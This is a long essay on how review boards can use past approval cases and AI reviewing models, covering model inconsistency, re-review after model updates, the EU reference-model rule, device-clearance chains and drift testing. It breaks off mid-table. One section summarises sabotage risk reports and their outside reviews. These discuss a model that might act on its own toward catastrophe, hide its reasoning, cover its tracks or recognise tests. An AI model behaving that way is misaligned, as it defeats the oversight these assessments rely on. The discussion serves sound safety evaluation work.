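A model that gives the same answer 200 times to one wording of a case may answer differently when the wording changes. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a contractor's "landscaping" policy covered a trampoline he had installed in the ground. They worded each question nine ways, including "yes or no?", "no or yes?" and "do you disagree that he is covered?" The models gave the same judgment under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs.

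Most of those models were small, none could reason step by step before answering, and some of the wordings were awkward enough to confuse a person. Newer models are much steadier. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent model families kept the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded moral dilemmas, though that is a small sample. But *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 models that grade other models' work and found that the number of parameters did not predict stability.

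Most of the remaining instability is in close calls. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that verdicts changed most often on dilemmas where a model had already given varying answers to identical questions. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models including Claude Opus and GPT-4o contradicted their own classifications of contested regulatory terms when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. A review board most needs precedents for close calls such as whether a letter counts as "automated" if a clerk has glanced at it.

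Different models can also disagree even when each one is perfectly consistent. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment on whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A company that chose between them on price would probably not notice that it had also chosen a legal philosophy.

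*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. That seems right when a model interprets a disputed word only once, from a single wording of the question. It is less convincing for questions that the rule clearly settles, where recent models make fewer mistakes than people do.

### Would a stricter reviewer be a better one?

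Posner doesn't think GPT-5's perfect score makes it a good judge. In the lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In his view, experienced judges depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result, and the public accepts the law partly because they do.

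The argument is weaker for risk review than for courts. A judge who bends a rule to help an injured woman may be doing justice, but a board member who bends one to help a friendly team is more likely to be passing a risk on to customers who have no say. Strictness also works well when a rule has a measurable purpose. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. A statistical model predicted this better than the judges did, and using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. The rate of wrongful refunds can be measured too, and a strict reviewer would probably be better at enforcing a limit of 1 in 100.

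But a strict reviewer is dangerous when the rule has a gap. For example, a policy written before agents could hire other agents may not cover that case. An experienced person may refuse because something seems wrong, and work out the reason later. Strictness also makes a mistaken rule more harmful, because nobody quietly ignores it.

Katz and Zamir found that models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, whereas people balanced the two. A company could use this rigidity by asking its reviewing model separately whether the policy allows a product and whether the product seems safe regardless of the policy. If the answers differ, people should decide. Nobody seems to have tried this for risk review, and the second answer could be just as unstable as the interpretations above.

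### A procedure for showing cases

Suppose the shop's board receives AR-031, a request for an agent that refunds delivery charges through a chat window.

**Reviewers should judge first without past cases.** Members should write down their votes and reasons before anyone opens the archive, as well as before the discussion. If a reviewing model takes part, it should judge the case several times, with the question worded differently each time. Three runs are too few because, if runs are independent, a model that approves in 80% of them will give three identical answers 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and the board would mistake the case for a clear one. With nine runs, that happens only 13% of the time. If the answers are split, people should decide.

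The clerk then gives reviewers the most similar past approvals and refusals, in equal numbers if possible, with the deciding reason and conditions for each. For example, listing AR-014 only as "approved" would be misleading because its approval depended on a daily check. If there is no similar refusal, the clerk should say so rather than add a dissimilar one to balance the numbers.

The reviewer should compare each past case with the current one in writing, listing the facts that match and the facts that differ, and saying which difference matters under the policy. She then gives a final decision and explains any change from her first vote. If the policy leaves the question open and she doesn't follow the closest past case, she has to explain which difference between the two cases justifies a different decision.

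A reviewing model can cite a case without using it, so its comparison needs an extra test. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, precedent stopped affecting its decisions, yet the model still cited precedent in 89% of its opinions. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested small open models on human rights cases. Swapping the authority's verdict changed 31% to 59% of their answers, while rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23%. The verdict clearly mattered, but many answers stayed the same after the swap. The shop can run the same test by reversing the outcome of AR-014 in a copy of the file and asking again. If the model reaches the same decision and still cites AR-014, the board shouldn't treat the citation as a reason for the decision. If the decision changes, someone should check that the recorded outcome is right.

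The clerk audits the stored outcomes by comparing each one with the signed minutes. She removes overruled cases from the search but keeps them in the archive. She should start with the cases that searches return most often, since a mistake there affects the most decisions, and then check approvals that led to an incident and refusals overturned on appeal. Each decision by a reviewing model needs a label identifying it as the model's and a list of the cases the model saw.

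The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | What experimenters have tested | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first without cases | Opus and Sol agreed with people more often when they saw no cases. | That an early vote protects a person or a model from the cases that follow. |
| Repeat the question in new wordings | Answers that vary between identical runs are more likely to change under small edits. | That nine runs are enough for approval decisions. |
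| Show both sides | Three cases from one side can move a decision a long way. | That a balanced set cancels the effect. |
| Compare in writing | Marking which cases apply improved accuracy when the marked cases decided the outcome. | That written reasons improve it further, or that people follow their own comparisons. |
| Audit outcomes | Wrong outcomes moved DeepSeek's decisions, even with near-copies removed. | That an audit finds enough of the errors to be worth its cost. |

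Nobody has tested the whole procedure. A company with thousands of reviews a year could test it by randomly choosing which requests get past cases after the first vote and which go straight to a final decision. People who know neither the votes nor the group would then judge a sample from each group. Suppose reviewers who saw cases changed their vote in 30 of 200 requests, and the outside judges agreed with the new vote in 20 of those and the old one in 10. Showing the cases would have improved a net ten decisions, which the company could weigh against the time spent reading them. It should count mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals separately, because showing cases may not be worthwhile if it prevents ten needless refusals but leads to the approval of one dangerous product.

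## When a changed model may rely on an earlier approval

The online shop approved AR-014, its refund agent, in September after testing a model called Larkspur 2.1. Suppose the vendor replaces that model with Larkspur 2.2 in January. The agent keeps its name, web form and $50 limit, and the approval record still reads "In force", but all 500 test requests went to Larkspur 2.1. The board has to decide whether the September approval extends to the new model, but it may not know that a decision is needed.

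Most updates change little, and people who retest everything soon do it carelessly, so the board has good reason not to start again with every update. Under the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), developers need not repeat earlier assessments "that are still appropriate", but it is hard to tell which ones are.

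### What should trigger a new review

A new version is the obvious trigger, but a product can also become riskier while its model stays the same.

| What changed | Example at the shop | What the board should do first |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Larkspur 2.1 becomes 2.2. | Repeat the September tests. |
| Settings | The agent gets more computing time for each answer. | Repeat the tests, since it may now be able to do more. |
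| Tools | It can change delivery addresses. | Treat it as a new request. |
| Users | The shop opens in Spain. | Test it in Spanish, which nobody did in September. |
| Data | It reads customers' old chat messages. | Decide whether this is a new factor against approval. |
| Purpose | Staff use it to decide which customers to ban. | Treat it as a new request. |
| Evidence | Someone tricks another shop's Larkspur agent out of money. | Try the same trick. |
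| Time | A year passes and nobody reports a change. | Check that nobody missed one. |

The Code of Practice contains a similar list for developers of the most advanced models. They must update their report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, if they have reason to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, new tools, a change in how the model is used, and better test methods that cast doubt on old results. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it involved another, similar model.

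Before release, developers also have to write down the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. AR-014 has a field for this called "What would change the answer". It is easier to agree on such conditions in advance than when a popular product is already running and one of the conditions has just occurred.

If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change. For other triggers, it has "a reasonable amount of time". A review board could similarly require its own teams to finish a reassessment before releasing a change, and set a deadline of, say, two weeks for reassessments prompted by outside news.

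The shop has less control than a developer because its vendor decides when the model changes. Many vendors sell access both to a fixed version and to a name that always leads to the latest one. The shop should use the fixed version and ask for notice before the vendor retires it. The retirement date is then the deadline for the next review.

### Approvals that expire

Triggers work only if someone notices the change and reports it. The people most likely to notice are usually on the product team, which has little to gain from another review. Several changes may also each be too small to report on its own.

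AR-014 has a review date of March 14, 2027, but no expiry date, so if everyone forgets the review, the agent keeps paying refunds. If the approval expired that day, the agent would have to stop.

Renewing approvals can be a nuisance, and a board that has to renew too many will sign them without looking. A company with 200 approved products would have about four renewals a week if approvals lasted a year, and about 15 if they lasted three months. How long an approval lasts should therefore depend on how much harm the product could do and how often its vendor updates the model. If the vendor updates the model every two months, a one-year approval could span six versions.

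The board can send a reminder two months ahead and choose a fallback, so that a useful product doesn't have to shut down because a clerk is away. At the shop, staff could approve each refund by hand until the board meets.

Under the Code of Practice, developers update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip an update if the model hasn't changed. A review board could likewise use a one-page form to renew its approval of an unchanged product. Someone outside the product team should first check that the product hasn't changed.

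### The EU rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code goes further and lets a developer rely partly on its assessment of a different model. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

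A *reference model* is an already assessed model that a developer compares with a newer one in order to reuse the earlier assessment. The comparison covers one risk at a time. For example, the developer might be able to reuse the assessment for biological weapons but still need to complete the full process for cyberattacks.

To serve as a reference for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions:

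1. The developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office. Alternatively, the model was on the market before the Code came out on July 10, 2025.
2. The developer can see enough of the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For anyone else's, the assumption holds only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces.
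3. There is no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The newer model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. After looking for risks afresh, the developer doesn't foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. On relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, the newer model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
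3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know, such as errors in the measurements.

Under the benchmark condition, a low score is good, because a model that is better at finding security holes is more useful to attackers as well as to customers. The rule is therefore mainly useful for smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model, and a developer's new flagship would rarely qualify.

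A developer whose model qualifies is spared four things:

- It doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release.
- It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model for that risk after release. For other models, that access includes the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model.
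- If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, it doesn't have to send the AI Office an update every six months.

The developer must still look for risks, run the benchmarks, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions. Most of the savings come from reducing outside scrutiny. This is reasonable for a plainly weaker model, but in a doubtful case it means fewer people can notice an error in the developer's comparison.

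A reference model can later lose its status, for example because an incident shows that its safeguards don't work. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped for the newer model. The newer model may have the same fault, and the developer can't simply wait out the six months, because an incident involving the reference model is also a ground for updating the newer model's report. If the newer model's risks turn out to be unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

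This is much better than an archive in which nobody knows which approvals depend on which. A review board can get the same effect if the "relied on" field also lists any earlier approval whose tests the new one reused.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

American regulators have compared new medical devices with old ones since 1976. Most devices of moderate risk reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the *predicate*. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the evidence must show that it is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA can ask for clinical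 data but usually doesn't.

A device that was already on sale when the modern rules took effect can be a predicate even if no regulator ever assessed it. The Code of Practice makes a similar allowance for older AI models.

DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that turns in a metal cup, was cleared through this procedure without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. British registry data showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years.

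*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the hip's ancestry back more than five decades and through 95 devices. Some of the ancestors were early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely stopped using. At each step a manufacturer had to show that its device resembled an earlier one, called a predicate, but the procedure didn't require anyone to find out how the predicate had fared in patients.

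Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) studied the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 through 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without any AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, so a device's clearance could depend on an earlier device that did a different task. Only a few recalls up to then might have involved the AI itself.

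The FDA has defended the procedure, and declined to abolish it when the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing it in 2011. In 2018 the FDA's leaders said that nearly a fifth of current clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. They argued that this didn't make the devices unsafe, but they wanted manufacturers to choose newer predicates so that devices would keep improving. The FDA has required a full approval application for metal-on-metal total hips since 2016.

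The small number of AI recalls only weakly supports the FDA's view. If a program misses slightly more tumors than its predecessor, doctors may never notice, and the program won't be recalled unless someone does. Newer predicates keep old technology out of the comparison, but they have the drawback of making each step smaller and the chain longer.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the shop's board accepts any update that makes at most 5% more wrongful payments than the version before. In September, Larkspur 2.1 paid 4 of the 100 testers who were owed nothing, or 400 per 10,000. If every update uses the whole allowance, the numbers are:

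| Updates since AR-014 | Wrongful payments per 10,000 | Rise since the last version | Rise since September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | – | – |
| 1 | 420 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 441 | 5% | 10.25% |
| 5 | 511 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 652 | 5% | 63% |

After ten updates of 5% each, the rate has risen by 1.05¹⁰ − 1, or 63%, and every version has passed. If the board instead allowed a rise of at most 10% from the September figure, the second update would fail, at 10.25%. The consistency check has the same weakness when reasons change gradually from case to case, but there each new risk at least appears on a list, whereas here the list of factors never changes.

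Small steps are also hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 4.2%, by the usual statistical standard, the shop would need about 154,000 test requests for each version. Detecting the rise from 4% to 6.5% over ten updates would take only about 1,200 for each version. A board should therefore compare each version with the first one as well as the previous one.

The shop should keep the September requests and the agent's answers as well as the score, because the vendor may retire Larkspur 2.1, and nobody could then run new tests on it. When the shop replaces an outdated test, it should run both the old and new tests once on the same version so that it can relate the two sets of scores.

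If a later version does better than the first, the board can make that version the new baseline. It should repeat the test before tightening the limit, because a lucky result on 100 requests could set a standard that no honestly tested product can meet. The board should never move the baseline because a version did worse.

A fixed limit is simpler where people can count the harm directly. AR-014 already has one. The board will look again if more than 1 in 100 refunds in a month are wrongful, and that limit stays the same however many times the vendor updates the model.

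The Code of Practice is less clear about whether a model that passed by comparison can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, "negligible" differences and "minor" gains could add up along the chain. The Code doesn't expressly rule out such chains. But a reference model released after the Code came out must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes models that pass by comparison as having skipped or reduced parts of it. The safer reading is that such a model can't be a reference until the developer has done the missing parts.

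US medical device law is more explicit about chains of approvals that involve planned changes. Since 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a manufacturer's planned changes to a device in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application. Another manufacturer that wants to use the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version from before those changes. Review boards could adopt this comparison rule almost unchanged.

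### Why the reason for the old approval matters

A new version can pass every comparison and still undermine the earlier approval. The old model may have been safe enough because it wasn't very capable, and the new version may be more capable.

Anthropic's risk assessments show how this can happen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The report gave three general reasons why the risk was so low. The model was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks. And it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

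Anthropic (2025) used evidence up to August 20 and came out on October 28. A conclusion about Opus 4 alone would have been of limited use by then, so the report also covers later models within a stated "scope of applicability".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed that the successor, Opus 4.1, fell within the scope, but partly on the basis of unpublished information about how the two models differed, so outsiders couldn't fully check the comparison. METR also wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. This corresponds to the deciding reason in an approval record.

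The first two of Anthropic's three reasons were about what Opus 4 couldn't do, so they were bound to weaken as models improved. In early 2026 Anthropic explained that it had committed to a new sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. This is a sensible trigger because it is easier to agree that a model is better than the last one than whether it has become dangerous.

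The deciding reason also changed. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the first general claim in the report on Claude Opus 4.6 was about Anthropic's standard training practices rather than the model's unreliability. Both reports reached much the same verdict, that the risk was very low but not negligible, so a reader who compared only the verdicts would have missed the change.

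In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic again begins with ability, arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". It also argues from experience with its earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. This is a fair use of past cases if the new models resemble the old ones, but Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

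In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

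This review was fairly light and used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. For a second review in November, METR had much more access to unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk of catastrophe from the July models low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

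An approval that rests mainly on limited ability gives the next model almost nothing to rely on. Its developer can reuse the test designs and the list of possible harms, but not the conclusion. Other reasons last longer:

| Reason for the old approval | Effect of a more capable model | What to check on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the dangerous thing. | The reason weakens, perhaps suddenly. | Whether it still can't, with the best tools and instructions available |
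| The model behaved well in tests. | Uncertain, since training may have changed its behavior and it may be better at recognizing a test. | New tests as well as the old ones |
| People catch its mistakes. | It may make fewer mistakes, but they may be harder to spot. | How many deliberately planted mistakes staff find |
| Staff can undo its mistakes. | The reason mostly holds. | Whether the delay and the daily check still work |

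AR-014 belongs in the last row, so the shop's board is in a fairly good position. Even if Larkspur 2.2 were much more capable than 2.1, staff could still cancel its refunds. But if the better model attracted ten times as many customers, staff might no longer have time to look at every refund within three days.

### Checking the product against its record

None of this helps if the product doesn't match its approval record. If someone switched off the three-day delay in October to please customers, for example, the approval stopped describing the agent long before the vendor changed anything.

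Software teams have the same problem with their design decisions, and Su and colleagues tested whether language models could check code against those decisions. They found 980 records in 109 repositories, containing 1,317 separate decisions that the teams had accepted or proposed. For each decision, a program picked out the five most similar pieces of code. A model then judged whether the code followed the decision, broke it, or didn't provide enough evidence to tell, and three other models checked its answer.

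The researchers checked 305 of these decisions by hand. The four models were right on 83% to 91% of them and caught 77% to 92% of the violations. They did worst on decisions that the code couldn't settle. Three of the four recognized only 64% to 69% of those. The fourth recognized 92%, but it also output "can't tell" for many decisions that the code did settle.

These models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and current ones would surely do better. They were also told to count a decision as broken if they found no trace of it in the code they saw, so some of the "violations" may be decisions that teams had not yet implemented.

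The types of mistake are more informative than the accuracy. At least one model was wrong in 92 of the 305 decisions, and 42% of those 92 were about infrastructure and deployment, such as how a team configures its servers. The program searched source code, so the models may never have received some of the relevant settings. Many approval conditions are also outside the source code. The three-day delay at the shop is a setting in the payment system, and the daily check is something people do, so a more capable model that reads only the agent's code won't find either.

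False alarms matter too. About a fifth of the hand-checked decisions were violations, which is probably more than a careful company would have. Suppose a company has 200 conditions and 10 are broken. Qwen3, one of the better models in the study, caught 92% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 4% of the other decisions. At those rates, it would find about nine of the broken conditions and raise about eight false alarms. A person could sort through 17 alarms in an afternoon, so the check would be worth running, but it should not shut down products by itself.

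*Context files* are a newer kind of record. Developers write them to tell AI coding agents how a project is organized, and the agents read them at the start of every session. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared 3,602 of these files, from 3,346 projects, with the code and its history.

The locations given in the files were mostly accurate. Of 41,090 statements about where a file or folder is, an estimated 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the projects' README files, which are written for people. When developers made a statement out of date by moving code, they corrected it 61% of the time, usually in the same change.

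Rules were less reliable. The files contained 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and 33 of them (18%) were already broken on the day they were written, usually by older code. Nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. Ghimire and Damian conclude that such rules often describe the design a team wants rather than the one it has. Changes made with an AI agent's help broke rules at a rate of 0.29%, against 0.16% for other changes, but with only 14 breaks in 7,480 changes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

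Approval conditions could fail in the same way. The board may write "Support staff check refunds every day" when the checks are only planned, and the file will look the same whether or not they ever begin. The board should therefore test each condition before launch and record the result. It should list any condition not yet met as unmet.

After launch, the shop can check different parts of AR-014 by different means:

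- *Version, instructions and tools.* A short program compares them with the record whenever the agent starts, and alerts the board's clerk if anything differs. No language model is needed.
- *Unannounced changes by the vendor.* The program sends the same 100 requests every week and saves the answers. This won't reveal a small rise in errors, but it may well show that the model has started to answer differently.
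- *The three-day delay.* The program reads the setting in the payment system, and a tester makes one small refund a month to confirm that it really stays pending.
- *The daily check.* The payment system's log shows whether anyone opened the list of refunds. To find out whether they looked properly, the support manager occasionally adds a wrongful refund and sees whether staff cancel it.

The shop also has to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. Ghimire and Damian cite a study of one company in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later. The company's architects often changed the design description to match the code. A product team will be tempted to do the same with an inconvenient condition, for example by changing "every day" to "regularly". Only the board should be able to change a condition, and it should do so in a new record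 that explains why the agent is still safe enough without the old condition. Until the board issues that record, the team has to restore the daily check or stop the refunds.

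## Replaying past cases to find drift

The checks on AR-014 can reveal a change in the shop's refund agent, but not a change in how the board decides. To detect that, the reviewers have to replay old cases, deciding them again with the outcomes hidden. A replay could also help explain why the bank's board refused the letter-writing tool in October after approving it in March.

Suppose the bank now has 900 approval records and is about to replace the reviewing model, which drafts the board's recommendations, with a newer version. The bank wants to know whether the newer version's recommendations will differ.

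### Choosing and freezing the cases

The bank could replay 200 of the 900 cases, drawn at random, plus about 30 close calls. It should count the close calls separately, because decisions on them change easily and would exaggerate the overall rate of change. For the same reason, they can reveal a small shift in strictness that clear cases would not. If the decision on a clear case changes, someone should look at it even if no other decision has changed.

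The choice of cases can greatly affect how much drift a replay finds. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive versions of several AI models review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. On one sample of new submissions, the share of papers that the model would accept fell by 68 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5. On 21 papers from the previous year, it fell by only 14 points. Opus 4.6 had accepted far fewer of the older papers, so a stricter version had fewer acceptances to reverse. Similarly, a bank would find no drift if it replayed only requests that every version would reject.

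Close calls are hard to identify from a few runs. Yao and colleagues chose 65 requests as close calls after four trial runs, but in 34 further decisions on each, DeepSeek approved only 24 of them between 25% and 75% of the time. The bank should therefore run the old model ten or more times on each candidate, then set those runs aside and collect new ones for the comparison. Otherwise, cases that looked close by chance will seem to have changed.

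Next, the clerk copies the request, the evidence and the policy as the reviewers had them on the day, leaving out anything the bank learned later, such as an incident. She also removes the outcome, the reasons, the dissent and any phrase that gives the outcome away, because seeing the recorded outcome can bias the new decision toward it. A condition, such as having a clerk read every letter, stays in the request if the product team offered it, but is removed as part of the outcome if the board demanded it. A reviewer who then approves the tool without the board's condition has become more lenient.

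People may also remember a case. The bank can give it to members who joined later, or disguise it by changing names and wording, but a disguise can alter the facts. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), AI models rewrote complaints as if different people had written them. Two other models checked the rewrites, and at least one flagged a material change in about 13% of them. Only about 2% were flagged by both, so many of the flags may be false alarms, but someone should still compare each disguised case with the original.

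### Changing one thing at a time

The bank's October refusal had three possible causes, and each needs its own replay:

| What the bank changes | What it holds fixed | What a changed outcome would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewing model, from the old version to the new one | The test results and the policy | The new version judges the same facts differently. |
| The test results, from 1 bad draft in 200 to 9 in 200 | The reviewing model and the policy | The product's decline is enough to change the decision. |
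| The policy, from the March reading of "automated financial advice" to the October one | The reviewing model and the test results | The new reading is enough to change the decision. |

If more than one of these replays gives a different outcome, each change tested in them would have been enough by itself to cause the refusal. If none does, the refusal may have needed two changes together. The bank should then try combinations of old and new, because the effect of one change can depend on another.

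The bank can't bring back the two board members who left, so it has only their past decisions. It can run the old and new versions of a reviewing model on the same day, but only while the vendor still offers the old one. It should run both before it switches, and store the cases, the settings and every answer, not just the totals.

Changes to settings count too. Guo replaced the long set of standing instructions in Anthropic's software with a single line. Opus 4.6 then accepted 57% of the papers instead of 82%, while Opus 5.5 gave all 24 papers the same ratings as before. If the bank changed its model and its software in the same week, it could easily blame the wrong one for any drift. The form of the question should also stay the same. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that an older model's scores for two answers conflicted with its direct choice between them in about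 23% of cases.

When the bank tests a new policy, it should keep the layout the same and edit only the words it means to change. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions about unchanged content.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' decisions change when they are given more or less of a policy. Several models judged which of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky broke the site's rules. About 95% of a model's decisions stayed the same when it received more of the policy. But on randomly chosen posts, the detailed rules cut the share that models flagged by roughly half. Few of those posts were harmful, so a small number of changed decisions had a large effect on the number flagged. The bank should therefore track how many refusals it gains or loses,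 as well as the share of all decisions that change.

### Measuring ordinary inconsistency

Some decisions will change from one run to the next even when the version and the cases stay the same. So before comparing two versions, the bank has to run the old one twice on the same cases and count the differences.

How often a model changes its decision on a repeated case varies considerably. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, GPT-4o-mini decided the same complaints again and matched its earlier decisions 97.2% of the time. When Guo repeated the reviews of about two dozen papers, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 each reversed its verdict on one paper, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, reversed its verdict on five. Models are less consistent on hard comparisons. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two answers was better, then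 asked again with the answers in the opposite order. The best models of the time, including GPT-5, contradicted themselves in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, and people did so in about a third of the more complex ones.

The usual method for people is a *noise audit*, in which several people decide the same cases separately. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in *Noise* (2021). The company's underwriters, who set premiums, each priced the same realistic cases. For every pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two prices by their average. The median was 55%, equivalent to premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, though executives had expected about 10%. For the adjusters who estimate the cost of claims, the median was 43%.

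Nobody at the company had noticed, because normally only one underwriter prices each case. Approvals have the same problem, since a board usually decides each request only once.

For approvals and refusals, the bank can count how many pairs of reviewers disagree. If five of seven reviewers approve a tool and two refuse, 10 of the 21 pairs disagree, or 48%. Averaging this percentage over 20 or 30 cases gives the chance that two randomly chosen reviewers would decide a case differently. If that chance is 25%, replacing two of three members could easily reverse a close decision, even if the new members are no stricter on average. The remedy is then a clearer policy or more reviewers per case, and there is no point in looking for the month when standards changed.

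Peer review gives some idea of how inconsistent reviewers can be. Guo compared human reviewers' ratings of 36,464 ICLR submissions. The correlation between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two was only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. Approval boards are probably more consistent when they apply a specific rule to test results, but a bank can't know whether its own board is without checking.

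### Is the shift real?

Suppose the old and new versions of the reviewing model each decide the bank's 200 random cases once. They disagree on 16. In 13 of those the new version approves what the old one refused, and in 3 it does the opposite.

*McNemar's exact test* sets aside the 184 unchanged cases and asks whether the changes lean in one direction. If the two versions were equally strict, each of the 16 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 13 or more heads in 16 tosses is

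(560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ = 697 / 65,536 ≈ 0.011

The four numbers on the left give the number of ways to get 13, 14, 15 and 16 heads. The bank would care equally about a shift toward refusal, so it doubles the result and gets *p* ≈ 0.02. If the versions were equally strict, a shift this large in either direction would appear only about once in 50 replays. The new version is probably more lenient. It approved ten more of the 200 cases overall, an increase of 5 percentage points.

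This evidence is decent but fragile. If one of the 13 had gone the other way, *p* would be 0.08. The test also assumes the cases are independent. If five of the 13 are nearly identical tools from one vendor, they should count as closer to one change than to five.

An even split between changes in each direction would give no sign of a shift in strictness, but it could still matter. Suppose the old version reaches a different decision in 3% of cases when the bank runs it twice. Two equally consistent versions with the same standards should then differ on about 6 of 200 cases, and the chance of 16 or more differences would be less than 1 in 1,000. With 8 changes in each direction, the new version would be no stricter overall but would be approving different products.

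Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If the bank runs a replay every month and treats *p* below 0.05 as a warning, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false warning in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) made 18 comparisons between neighboring models and corrected for their number. Only two differences remained significant, both between a very small model and the next size up. The bank can use a stricter threshold or repeat a worrying replay on 200 new cases.

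If replaying 100 cases turns up no changed decisions, the true rate of change could still be about 3%. At a true rate of *q*, the chance of seeing no changes in 100 cases is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3%. At a company with 30,000 reviews a year, a 3% rate would mean 900 changed decisions. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 cases without a change. A board with 30 records can only rule out rates above roughly 10%, so it will learn more from reading the changed cases than from estimating the rate.

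### Shifts between real models

Guo's study is the closest thing to a replay on a large scale. Every model received the same papers and the same instructions within eight days in November 2026, so differences in the papers can't explain the results. Ratings ran from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as acceptance. On randomly drawn submissions:

| Models compared | Papers | Accepted by the earlier model | Accepted by the later model | Changed to rejection | Changed to acceptance |
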